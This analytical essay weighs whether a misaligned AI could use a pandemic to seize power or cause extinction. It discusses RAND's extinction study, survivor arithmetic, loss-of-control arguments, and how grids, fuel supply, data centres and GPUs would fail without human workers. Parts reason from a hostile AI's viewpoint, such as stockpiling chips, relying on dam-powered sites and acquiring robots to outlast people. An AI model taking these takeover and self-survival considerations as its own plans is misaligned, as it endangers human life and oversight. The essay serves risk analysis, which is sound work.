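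The two statements are compatible, because a model can greatly help a capable group without enabling it to make something new. But the verdict depends on the company's threshold, and a verdict reached under one version may not hold under another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report.

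OpenAI has begun to test something closer to the takeover case. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out by itself, using harmless stand-in organisms. Another test, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, measures how well the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. These tests bear on whether an AI could plan and direct research, which the trial with novices did not examine. But a simulation leaves out physical handling, which is the central issue in the dispute about tacit knowledge.

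This kind of threshold also covers a model's abilities, not its aims, which are the subject of premise 1. Anthropic assesses misalignment separately in its report, and claims that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely in the models covered. That is a developer's opinion of its own products, and the report lists the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes.

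*The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (Homeland Security News Wire, October 2026) finds no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen. Premise 4 is a claim about future systems, and no known case confirms it yet.

### Losing control of a weapon that copies itself

Self-replication saves an attacker the trouble of manufacturing, but once a disease is reproducing in people, nobody can halt production, inspect what is produced or decide where it goes.

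The most obvious difficulty is that the user cannot recall a pathogen once it is spreading, even if the other side surrenders or the user discovers a mistake. Stopping it would require either a treatment or vaccine and the means to deliver it, or the cooperation of the people under attack.

Self-replication also makes a pathogen hard to target. The disease spreads through human contact, so it could reach the people an AI relied on through their families, colleagues and neighbours.

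Pathogens also change as they spread. Errors occasionally occur when a genome is copied, and the variants that spread best become more common, whether or not they serve the attacker's purpose. A new variant might cause milder or more severe disease, or infect people who were immune to earlier ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, existing vaccines gave less protection against infection as new variants emerged.

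This is a particular problem for Shulman's suggestion that an AI might give a countermeasure to those who surrendered. If the pathogen changed enough, the countermeasure could stop working, and the AI would have to replace it, perhaps repeatedly, during a pandemic. Using the weapon selectively might therefore take a lot of resources, even if producing it took few.

The attacker also could not be sure of the result beforehand, because the course of an epidemic depends on how people respond, including whether they stay at home, close borders or trust their governments. Even an AI that understood biology very well would have to predict how billions of frightened people would react to events that none of them had seen before.

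Even an AI that wanted everyone dead could not count on a pathogen to kill them all, because a variant that spreads well may kill a smaller share of the people it infects than the original did.

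## Why a pandemic might not kill everyone

In May 2025, RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They did not address whether an AI would try to kill everyone, and they counted an attempt as successful only if no humans survived.

### The RAND study

The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and scattered. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that they then tried to disprove it, which would have taken only one convincing scenario. They examined three: nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

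Nuclear war was the weakest candidate. Vermeer writes that the world has too few warheads to irradiate all its farmland, and that the fires would raise less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The climate scenario worried the team more. Ordinary warming would leave some places habitable, but certain industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team's report called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the team could not see clearly what AI would contribute.

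The team could not determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk, and wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility". That is compatible with Vermeer's description of pandemics as a plausible threat, since a plausible event can still be unlikely. The team thought an AI's main difficulty would be reaching every community, rather than making a disease deadly enough, because communities would inevitably cut themselves off once they saw a species-ending pandemic coming.

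The study concludes that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

1. **Intent.** It must have human extinction as an objective.
2. **Control of physical systems.** It must be able to operate the equipment that creates the threat.
3. **Persuasion and concealment.** It must get people to help, and hide what it is doing for long enough to succeed.
4. **Survival without people.** It must keep running after its human maintainers are gone, because it would still have to deal with the survivors.

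The RAND team judged that an AI lacking any one of the four requirements would fail to kill everyone. The first requirement is much stricter than premise 1 of the argument for biological attack, which requires only that an AI's aims conflict with human ones. By RAND's reasoning, an AI that wanted only to end human interference would leave survivors. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but the team studied only three routes to extinction, and these did not include an AI-run industry that made the planet unlivable as a side effect of its growth.

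The fourth requirement matches premise 5, and it is especially demanding here because the killing would take so long. An AI trying only to disrupt governments might need to keep operating for weeks, but one trying to kill everyone would have to continue until it had found the last isolated group, even as society collapsed.

RAND's Vermeer says extinction would be very hard to cause, though "not completely out of the realm of possibility". But his team did not confirm its hypothesis, since one scenario remained unresolved and another may have refuted it. RAND's evidence about an AI acting alone is also more limited than the report's title suggests. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) points out that humans still oversaw and carried out the attack in RAND's pathogen scenario.

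### Counting the survivors

To show how hard it would be to kill everyone, Vermeer gives the example of a disease that kills 99.99 per cent of people. Out of eight billion people, 800,000 would survive. The table shows the number of survivors for other death tolls.

| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8 billion | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | The world's population in the mid-1970s |
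| 90% | 800 million | The world's population in the mid-1700s |
| 99% | 80 million | Germany today |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | San Francisco |
| 99.99994% | About 5,000 | A small town |

The last row is close to the few thousand people whom Vermeer considers enough for the species to recover eventually. To reduce 800,000 survivors to 5,000, an attacker would have to kill more than 99 per cent of them.

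Survival could be harder than the total number of survivors suggests. If the 800,000 were spread evenly, a city of a million would have a hundred survivors and a town of 10,000 would have one. They would have to find each other as well as food. The Sociable quotes RAND's warning that a much smaller population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe", so extinction might follow later even if enough people survived the disease.

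The 99.99 per cent figure also assumes that the disease reaches everybody, which epidemics do not normally do. A standard formula in epidemiology, the final-size equation, gives the share of a population that an epidemic infects before it burns out:

z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

Here z is the share of people who catch the disease, and R0 is the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. By the end of the epidemic, the average person has had R0 × z contacts that could have passed on the disease. If those contacts fall on people at random, some people get several and others get none. Those who get none escape infection, and the chance of this is exp(−R0 z).

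If each case infects two others and 80 per cent of people eventually catch the disease, the average person has 1.6 dangerous contacts. The chance of escaping infection is then exp(−1.6), or about 20 per cent, which is consistent with 80 per cent catching it. If each case infects three others, about 6 per cent escape. In a world of eight billion, about 1.6 billion people would escape in the first case and 480 million in the second, and they would be alive even if the disease killed everyone who caught it.

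If a disease killed 99.99 per cent of those who caught it, and each case infected two others, about 640,000 people would catch it and survive, while 1.6 billion would never catch it. Nearly all the survivors would therefore be people who were never infected, and making the disease deadlier would not kill them.

The equation behind these figures assumes that everyone in the world is equally likely to meet anyone else, that nobody is immune at the start, that people who recover cannot catch the disease again, and that no one changes their behaviour. It also describes a single epidemic that starts from a few cases and runs its course. A disease that kept circulating could later infect people who escaped the first time, so the equation can overstate how many survive. It is not a forecast, and it leaves out deaths from hunger or lack of medical care.

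### Why isolation matters so much

In the equation, people escape by luck. Isolation lets them improve their chances, and it does so in two ways.

One reason a pandemic might not kill everyone is that people can reduce their contacts. If each case of a disease would normally infect three others on average, halving everyone's contacts from the start would lower that number to 1.5. The share of people who escaped infection would rise from about 6 per cent to about 42 per cent. Real people would react late and unevenly, so the benefit would be smaller. But a very deadly disease would give them a far stronger reason to stay at home than COVID-19 did. Even in that pandemic, restrictions in Wuhan and the rest of Hubei province may have cut the number of cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020, according to research cited in Thorstad's *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023).

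Some people might also survive because they are completely cut off from everyone else. An island that no infected person reaches has no cases, however contagious the disease is elsewhere, so an attacker who wanted extinction would need the disease to arrive everywhere. Suppose there are 100 cut-off communities, each big enough to last and each with a 95 per cent chance of becoming infected. If the chances are independent, the probability that the disease reaches all 100 is only about 0.6 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance for each, it is about 37 per cent.

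The example assumes that each community's risk is independent, which is optimistic because communities that depend on the same supply ships could all catch the disease from them. Communities also have to stay isolated, and one that runs short of food or medicine may have to let people in. Still, the example shows why RAND regarded isolated groups as the key obstacle to extinction. In either version, most of the groups would be lost, but humanity would still have a good chance of surviving.

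### The dispute over biological extinction risk

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed review of what could kill everyone, reports that the 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's people. Epidemics brought by European colonists killed an estimated 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas. Both left survivors whose descendants are alive today. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of human extinction.

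Disease contributed to only 3.7 per cent of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Thorstad notes just one confirmed case of a mammal going extinct from disease, a species of rat. It lived only on Christmas Island, a small, remote island in the Indian Ocean, whereas people live on every continent.

The history of pandemics is a weaker guide to deliberate attacks, because nobody designed or spread those diseases to kill everyone. The best-known high estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 30 from an engineered pandemic and 1 in 10,000 from a natural one.

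Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, examined Ord's case for these numbers and found mostly facts that sceptics also accept. Laboratories have had dangerous leaks, but a thousand-page study of risky virus research commissioned by the American government modelled at most 80 million deaths, about 1 per cent of humanity. An expert Thorstad quotes doubts that the Soviet biological weapons programme produced anything that would have changed the outcome of a battle. More people will be able to misuse biotechnology as it spreads, but Thorstad objects that Ord then asks what would happen if a murderous group got hold of it, instead of giving an argument.

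Ord gave Aum Shinrikyo as an example of such a group, saying it wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad says this is false. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that the cult wanted to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. On either account, the cult did not aim at human extinction in the strict sense.

Readers of Thorstad's essay made two good replies. He had remarked that nobody would expect even one existential catastrophe if COVID-19 happened 10,000 times. A commenter answered that the worry is about much deadlier diseases, so the relevant question is how many of 10,000 different pandemics would kill over half or over 90 per cent of those infected. The other reply was that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that there can be no direct evidence about it yet.

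The second reply has some force, but it doesn't justify any particular estimate. If the evidence does not exist yet, it cannot support an estimate of 1 in 30 any more than one in a million. Thorstad's essay shows that a high estimate lacks support, but not that the risk is low. He does not claim that the risk is zero, and Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) quotes him saying that people should still take existential threats seriously.

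Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different outcomes. Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe, which includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, even if people survive. For extinction alone, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a study in which Millett and Snyder-Beattie judged the likelihood from a bioweapon "extremely low". ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks disease is more plausible as a contributor to extinction than as its sole cause. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which is among the more worried groups, reports estimates of extinction risk from above 1 in 10,000 to as high as 1 in 100 over the next century. Even the top of that range is less than a third of Ord's figure for existential catastrophe.

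In October 2026, a commission convened by the medical journal The Lancet singled out only nuclear conflict and malicious use of AI as extinction risks, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*. The commission expected natural pandemics to cost about 10 billion years of healthy life by 2100, roughly as many as malicious AI, but did not single them out as an extinction risk. Its forecasters disagreed widely about AI, and its AI figures are theoretical because no such event has happened. An accompanying editorial, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), called the likelihood of both dangers low. Unlike the commission, RAND did not think nuclear war could cause human extinction.

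None of these estimates is for an AI that releases a pathogen to take power. Much of Thorstad's evidence concerns what terrorists, hobbyists and the Soviet state could do, and a far more capable attacker might not share their limitations. The argument from dispersal applies better to an AI attacker, because people would be just as scattered and just as inclined to isolate themselves.

### Could loss of control come first?

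A month after RAND published its study, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that raises awareness of such dangers, replied with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND had no reason to think a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that people had thought of. More importantly, it argued that RAND had assumed the wrong order of events, since an AI could take control first, with comparatively few deaths, and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

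The Observatory argues that conquerors usually win by showing their strength and disabling their opponents, and rarely by killing everyone in the territory they want. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The attack killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million, roughly 0.01 per cent of the population, and the Netherlands then surrendered.

One commenter objected that this changed the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only ways of killing everyone, and said the Observatory should provide its own counterexample. The Observatory replied that whoever controls a population can do what they want with it, and that an AI in that position would not need to hurry.

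The reply exposes a gap in RAND's reasoning. The obstacles RAND describes apply when people can retreat to remote places and fight back, and people who had already lost control to an AI might be unable to do either. The difficulty of killing everyone in one attack is therefore poor evidence that humanity would survive a takeover in the long run.

But Rotterdam is a weak precedent for how easily humans could lose control. The German army had already been fighting its way across the country for four days, and it threatened to bomb other cities. The Dutch surrendered to an enemy they could identify, and most of them could expect to survive the occupation. People would have little reason to surrender to an AI that seemed likely to kill them anyway. The occupation also ended after five years, because powerful countries kept fighting Germany. A takeover could be permanent only if no such countries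 remained.

"Loss of control" can also mean something much milder than what the Observatory means by it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with potentially catastrophic results. People might recover from such an incident within days. The Observatory's claim that the AI could take billions of years assumes that control, once lost, will probably stay lost.

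The reply also gives little support to the claim that an AI would use a pathogen. If an AI can take control with few deaths, it doesn't need a pandemic to do so. The Observatory also doesn't explain why an AI already in control would want to kill the people it ruled.

### How a takeover could succeed without extinction

To take power, an AI must stop people from resisting effectively. Their ability to resist depends much more on whether they can still organise, communicate and use their weapons than on how many are alive. The 800,000 survivors of Vermeer's hypothetical disease might rebuild humanity over many centuries. In the meantime, a hundred people in the remains of a large city could do little about an AI that controlled the surrounding country, if it was still working.

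A pandemic that killed far fewer people might also break organised resistance. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "wildfire" scenario from Gopal and colleagues, in which a pandemic disrupts food, water, electricity and policing until civilisation collapses. Most people could still be alive when their governments failed. But a collapse leaves nobody in control, and the AI would gain power only if it could operate in conditions that had stopped governments from functioning.

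Past plagues suggest that such a collapse would not necessarily follow. Ord writes, in a passage that Thorstad quotes with approval, that the great bubonic plagues killed 25 to 50 per cent of people in the affected regions without bringing down civilisation across Europe. Medieval Europe may have been better able to withstand a pandemic than we are, since most of its people lived close to the fields that fed them, while modern cities depend on much longer supply lines. Even so, rulers and institutions can outlast losses that seem unsurvivable, so an AI could kill a third of humanity and still have to fight the rest.

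At the other extreme, people might lose power without anybody dying. The policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux has worked with Moon, who co-wrote the extinction study, on a model of how AI could gradually erode human agency. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says that the loss might happen without a clear, dramatic moment, and might even feel like a relief as decisions became easier. Eventually AI would have shaped every option that people had to choose from. This could happen without any of RAND's four requirements for extinction being met in full. Isolation makes extinction by disease difficult because it can keep a virus out of a remote village, but it would not give the villagers a say in how the world is run.

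## What mass death would do to power, chips and data centres

Premise 5, that an AI could carry on after an attack, depends on machines that people now maintain every day. Those machines would not all stop at once. A data centre might lose electricity within days of losing its staff, but its chips could still work years later if somebody restored the power.

*Institutions* (2006), a chapter of the American government's plan for an influenza pandemic, advises employers to assume that up to 40 per cent of their staff may be absent for about two weeks at the height of a wave. That figure includes people who are ill, in quarantine, caring for relatives or afraid to come in.

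For comparison, the chapter cites the 1918 influenza, which killed about 0.5 per cent of Americans. If workers died at that rate, about 80 times as many would be absent at the peak as would die. Nearly all of them would eventually return to work, whereas most of those missing after a disease that killed half of humanity would not.

The effect also depends on how quickly people die. In Yudkowsky's scenario, everyone dies within the same second, so every control room empties at once. In an epidemic, absences build up over weeks, which gives operators time to stock up on fuel, shut some equipment down safely or move into the plant. How long any one site can keep running is counted from when it no longer has enough people to run normally.

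### The first hours and days

A power grid has to produce almost exactly as much electricity as its customers use, from moment to moment. Automatic controls raise and lower the output of generators as demand changes, and disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second. People in control rooms do the slower work, such as deciding which power stations will run tomorrow, sending power around a line that is out for repair, and working out what an alarm means.

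A grid without operators could therefore keep running, perhaps for hours and possibly for days, until a fault occurred that the automatic controls could not fully correct. When one power station stops unexpectedly, the others have to supply more. If they can't, automatic systems cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. If that isn't enough, more stations disconnect to protect their own equipment, and the blackout spreads.

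Not every failure spreads like this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how disasters involving AI might grow, warns that a connection between systems is not enough to show that a failure will spread from one to another. Spare equipment, alternative suppliers and skilled people can contain it. But a pandemic removes skilled people in many regions at about the same time, so a region in trouble may have no neighbours with crews to lend.

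When the grid fails, a large data centre normally switches automatically to batteries and, soon afterwards, to diesel generators. People still have to deliver more diesel, however. Kelley and Osterholm (2008), in *Pandemic Influenza, Electricity, and the Coal Supply Chain*, note that the fuel kept beside emergency generators typically lasts for hours, not days, after which the owners rely on contracts for emergency deliveries. Most of the refineries that make the diesel cannot keep working without outside power, and use their own generators only to shut down safely, which can take up to 48 hours. A long enough blackout would therefore cut off the data centres' supply of diesel.

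If its cooling pumps or fans stopped, a data centre would lose cooling before it ran out of fuel. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and without cooling the servers in a busy data centre can overheat within minutes. They normally switch off before they are damaged, so the AI would stop running, but its files and most of its hardware would survive.

Restarting a power grid after a total blackout takes people. Most large power stations need electricity to start up, so operators begin with a few that can start alone, such as some hydroelectric dams, and use these to start the others. They then reconnect the network a piece at a time, adding customers only as fast as the growing supply allows, while crews check equipment on site. Even facilities that would be expected to have backup power sometimes lack it. When a blackout hit the north-eastern United States one afternoon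 in August 2003, New York City's health department had to run its emergency operations centre without power until two the next morning. Its staff could keep working, but a data centre's servers would have stopped without electricity.

### Fuel, crews and repairs over the following weeks

If the grid came through the first days, its next problem would be fuel. Kelley and Osterholm studied coal, which supplied 48.6 per cent of American electricity in 2007. Power stations then kept enough for about 30 days on average. How long a stock like that lasts depends on how far deliveries fall short of use:

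T = S / (d − s)

Here T is the number of days until the stock runs out, and S is the stock, measured in days of normal use. Demand (d) and deliveries (s) are fractions of their normal levels. If deliveries fall by 20 per cent and demand stays normal, a 30-day stock of coal lasts 150 days. If demand also falls by 10 per cent, it lasts 300 days. If demand falls as far as deliveries do, the coal never runs out.

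A disruption in 2005 fits this arithmetic fairly well. In May of that year two trains derailed on a railway serving the largest American coalfield. The railway companies reopened the tracks within three weeks, but the upgrade work that followed left some utilities with 15 to 20 per cent less coal than usual for several months. By the formula, a 20 per cent shortfall over 100 days uses up 20 days of coal. By September many power stations had less than ten days' supply and a few had two. One large station in Georgia imported coal from Indonesia, because its boilers could not burn the kind mined nearby. Utilities were still rebuilding their stocks in 2007.

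That disruption involved damaged track, whereas a pandemic would leave the track intact but sicken or kill workers. In 2007, 6,399 miners in the same coalfield dug about 480 million tons, roughly 75,000 tons each. Mines this mechanised need few workers, but each absence can hold back a lot of coal. Kelley and Osterholm calculate that if a single truck driver missed ten shifts, 40,000 tons would stay at the mine, enough to fill three trains. A long-distance coal train might also need 11 crews in turn, each of which had memorised its own stretch of track. If each crew had a 90 per cent chance of being available and no one could stand in, only about 31 per cent of trains would have every crew they needed.

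The 1918 pandemic disrupted coal supplies. That August, the New York Times reported that Germany had shipped no coal to Switzerland for four days and that many miners had stopped work because of influenza. Toronto ran short of fuel that autumn. However, the First World War had already strained supplies, so influenza may not have caused all of the shortages.

Coal now provides less than a fifth of American electricity, and natural gas provides the most. A gas-fired station does not need trains, but it usually keeps little fuel on site and depends on a steady pipeline flow, so it may have less time to react than a station with a month's coal in the yard. DECC, then Britain's energy ministry, said in its pandemic plan for oil and gas producers that it was very uncertain what level of staff absence would cause a gas emergency.

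Repairs would also fall behind. Between 1984 and 2006, American organisations reported 861 disturbances to the power supply, about 37 a year. Kelley and Osterholm attribute about 44 per cent of them to weather, nearly 30 per cent to equipment failure and only 5 per cent to supply shortages. Storms would still damage the grid during a pandemic, and the crews who repair it would need supplies and somewhere to stay. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the biggest problem for the people restoring power was a lack of food, water and shelter, and they slept in their trucks.

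### What COVID-19 tested

In July 2020, the president of NERC, the organisation responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, told federal regulators that the pandemic had not so far made the grid less reliable (Robb, 2020, *Statement of James B. Robb*). Utilities had been planning for a pandemic for years. Before the expected autumn wave of swine flu, NERC (2009) had listed scenarios in which 20, 30 and 40 per cent or more of workers were absent at the peak, and half as many for the rest of the wave.

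Some power stations housed their staff to keep them from catching the disease. The Electric Power Research Institute reports that two shifts typically moved into a hotel for 14 days without outside contact, while two more isolated at home, ready to replace them. Other stations put people in camping trailers in the car park. Under earlier emergency plans, a station might have done this after losing 40 per cent of its control-room operators or 20 per cent of its instrument and control technicians. In 2020 some companies acted long before they reached those levels, and others never needed to.

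The arrangement worked because society outside the gates was still functioning. Caterers cooked for the crews, drivers took them to work in chartered vans, and some hotels had security guards. It also required a second set of healthy workers. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If half of them died, the rest would have to work 80 hours each. If nine in ten died, there would be fewer than one survivor for every two posts. No station could run with so few people. The survivors from ten stations might together run one, if they could reach it and were willing to leave their families.

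COVID-19 also showed which jobs need someone on site. NERC's *Pandemic Response* (2021) records that some grid operators moved tasks that required no licence from control-room staff to people working at home. Power stations also sent clerks, buyers and finance staff home, but kept operators and at least a skeleton crew of mechanics, electricians and chemical technicians on site. An AI without robots could plausibly take over much of the work done from home, since people were already doing it on a computer, but it could not do the mechanics' work. Control-room operators also do much of their work on a screen, but companies have security and regulatory reasons to keep that work on site.

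The pandemic is much weaker evidence about mass death. Wormuth, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics*, give a worldwide total of one million reported deaths by late September 2020, or about one person in 8,000. The final toll was far higher, but even 20 million deaths would be only a quarter of one per cent of humanity. Utilities showed they could cope with temporary absences and with keeping crews apart. This doesn't show what would happen if a third of the engineers died, let alone nine-tenths. Earlier outbreaks are no better a guide. Wormuth and colleagues found that swine flu in 2009 was too mild to test the utilities' plans, and that SARS a few years before had caused more alarm than disruption.

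They describe the loss of institutional knowledge as a devastating risk. If enough workers died, a utility would have to spend massive sums to regain their knowledge. After a pandemic on the scale considered here, money might not help, because the people the utility would normally hire would be dead too. An AI that had read every manual could advise the survivors. How useful its advice would be depends on how much of the work relies on tacit knowledge. Experts disagree about the same question for laboratory skills.

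### Months and years without spare parts

Engineers generally design grids so that losing any one major component does not cause a blackout. Without repairs, each fault reduces that safety margin, and a later fault that would once have been harmless can black out a city. Many of the early problems would be mundane, such as clogged filters, leaking pump seals, and untrimmed trees growing into power lines. Surviving crews could take spare parts from warehouses and from power stations that had already closed.

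Large transformers are a harder case. They raise the voltage so that electricity can travel long distances with little loss, then lower it again at the other end. Manufacturers usually build the biggest ones to order, and a single unit can weigh hundreds of tonnes. Deliveries were slow even before the current data-centre boom. Kelley and Osterholm report that by 2007 growing world demand had lengthened the wait for power equipment in general, in some cases by a year.

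Large transformers commonly last for decades. If, for illustration, 2 per cent failed each year, a grid that began with 1,000 would still have about 900 after five years. With far fewer customers, it might have many spares. Moving a spare to where it was needed would be difficult, because that takes heavy vehicles, passable roads and a crew who know how to connect it. A shortage of transformers would probably weaken the grid over many years, unless a severe storm destroyed several in the same area.

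### How long the chips would last

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. AI Impacts estimates that GPUs last about five to seven years. Owners may retire a GPU that still works because a newer one does more with the same electricity, but an AI that couldn't buy newer chips would keep using the old ones.

If 9 per cent of an AI's working GPUs failed permanently each year and nobody replaced them, about 52 per cent would still work after seven years (0.91^7), and half would have failed a few months later. The 9 per cent is invented, and the result depends heavily on it.

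| Hardware lost each year | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Time until half is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 13.5 years |
| 9% | 91% | 62% | 39% | 7.3 years |
| 22% | 78% | 30% | 9% | 2.9 years |
| 46% | 54% | 5% | 0.2% | 1.1 years |

The last two rows come from figures that IBM published about its own AI infrastructure. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, IBM met hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent per month, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If all the failures had been permanent, IBM would have lost between 22 and 46 per cent of the hardware in a year. That assumption is pessimistic because vendors can repair some failed parts, but an AI with no vendors might have to treat those parts as lost.

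Other failures need no repair. *Leto* (2026), another paper on fault recovery, separates failures that end a computing job but leave the hardware usable from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. Across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes resolved 73 per cent of failures. An AI in control of its own servers could presumably do these restarts itself, so the number of interruptions overstates how fragile the chips are.

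The AI could also work around some faulty chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions, but the job still spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training. GPU calculation errors were once the most common cause, but engineers reduced them, partly by quickly taking faulty chips out of use. A firmware bug in some storage drives caused a growing number of failures, and an AI might be able to fix such a bug remotely.

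*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation of a research system with 1,168 GPUs. Its GPU servers were available 99.5 per cent of the time on average, which means each was out of service for about seven minutes a day. Engineers were on hand throughout to reset GPUs, restart servers and replace chips that repeatedly failed. One server was out of use for 23 hours while it finished its existing jobs and restarted. One memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring system had prompted anyone to reset the GPU.

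Results also vary between generations of chips. Cui and colleagues found memory to be more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware. Yet in the job on 32,000 GPUs, memory caused 22.9 per cent of interruptions, about three times as many as faulty calculation did. The two results come from different chips, and *Leto* cites a study in which the newer H100 had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100, possibly because it has more memory. None of these studies measured how many chips would fail permanently each year in an unmaintained data centre.

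A GPU is also useless if the server around it fails. Suppose that 9 per cent of servers lost some other vital part each year, such as a power supply, independently of the GPUs. After seven years, only about 27 per cent of the GPUs would still work and be in a working server. A technician could raise that figure by moving good GPUs out of broken servers.

### Why replacement chips would be slow to come

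AI Impacts describes the supply chain for advanced GPUs as one of the most complicated ever created, with stages spread across the world and only a few important companies at each. A modern chip takes hundreds of processing steps over several months. The factory needs very pure water, special chemicals and as much electricity as a small city, and an interruption can spoil the chips being made. Production could not restart until power, water and long-distance transport were all reliable again.

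Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers, who learned it through apprenticeship and experience. AI Impacts notes that other organisations have struggled to copy it even while those engineers are alive. Suppose making a chip takes 50 specialities, each known to just 20 people, and a pandemic kills nine people in ten at random. Any one speciality has an 88 per cent chance of keeping at least one expert, but the chance that all 50 do is about 0.15 per cent. The real odds are probably better, because specialities overlap and an AI with good records could fill some of the gaps. Surviving experts would still have to find one another, perhaps across continents, and train new colleagues.

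An AI might try to persuade or force the survivors to help. AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small group the AI had chosen, because the AI would need everyone with the relevant skills, wherever they lived.

One reader complained that AI Impacts had overstated the difficulties because it never looked for ways around them from the AI's point of view. The complaint has some merit. An AI that saw the shortage coming could collect spare chips beforehand or run a smaller model on fewer of them. It could also leave most of its chips switched off, which would probably make them last longer. None of this would produce new chips, but an AI that needed only a tenth of its hardware could lose much of it and keep running.

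### Falling demand and sites with their own power

Mass death would also remove most of the customers competing with an AI for electricity. EPRI reports that demand was typically 10 per cent lower around the world during COVID-19. In Ontario it fell by 1,000 to 2,000 megawatts, which Wormuth and colleagues compare to the city of Ottawa no longer using power. Demand would fall far more if most people were dead and most factories closed. If it dropped by 80 per cent, a 30-day stock of coal would last 150 days without deliveries.

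A sudden drop in demand also causes problems, because supply has to fall just as quickly. Wormuth and colleagues write that the changes in 2020 put the system under significant stress even with fully staffed control rooms. Many large power stations cannot run far below their normal output, so operators would have to shut some down. A grid with few stations running has less backup when one fails.

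An AI might depend on a few data centres near a power source that needs no regular fuel deliveries, rather than try to save the whole grid. A hydroelectric dam is probably the best candidate, since the river supplies the energy and the turbines need few staff, though people still have to clear debris and maintain the gates and bearings. Nuclear reactors commonly run for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, but they need trained operators and shut down automatically when readings go outside safe limits. Solar panels can last for decades and have few moving parts, but they produce nothing at night, and over a year a large solar farm averages only about a quarter of its maximum output. An AI could cope with nightly outages better than a hospital could, because it could stop every evening and resume in the morning.

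Small separate grids tend to be less reliable than large ones, as Wormuth and colleagues note of the rural micro-grids that many African countries rely on. When a generator breaks, a large network can draw power from elsewhere, but a data centre that relies on one dam cannot. Survivors might also want the dam's electricity, and they could reach the switches to divert it.

Some of the chips at such a site could last for decades. If it began with 10,000 GPUs and lost 9 per cent of them a year, it would still have 1,000 after about 24 years, enough to run the 80-terabyte model in Shulman's example from 2023. But a cheaper part, such as a cooling pump, would probably break long before then, and an AI without robots could not replace it.

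## When AI systems could run without people

The argument from AI Impacts that an AI would doom itself by killing everyone today has three premises:

1. AI systems run on hardware that people power, repair and replace.
2. If everybody died, the AI could not do that work itself.
3. The AI has long-term goals, so it needs to survive in order to keep pursuing them.

Nobody seriously disputes that AI systems currently depend on people. AI Impacts admits that the assumption that a misaligned AI would have long-term goals might be false. But an AI without such goals would also have less reason to seize power, so dropping the assumption weakens both the case for expecting an attack and the case against it. The remaining risk would be something like murder-suicide, which some people commit. AI Impacts considers this a real problem, though a smaller one than an AI that kills to gain power.

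Most of the disagreement is about how long the second premise will stay true. The reader who complained that AI Impacts never considered the problem from the AI's side agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long. The reader suggested imagining a human with as much influence as an AI might have in a decade or two, such as the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what that person could do to make it easier for an AI to keep running without people. The reader didn't answer this, but buying robots would be an obvious start. Companies already buy them to save money, so an AI's dependence on people could shrink without any person or AI planning it.

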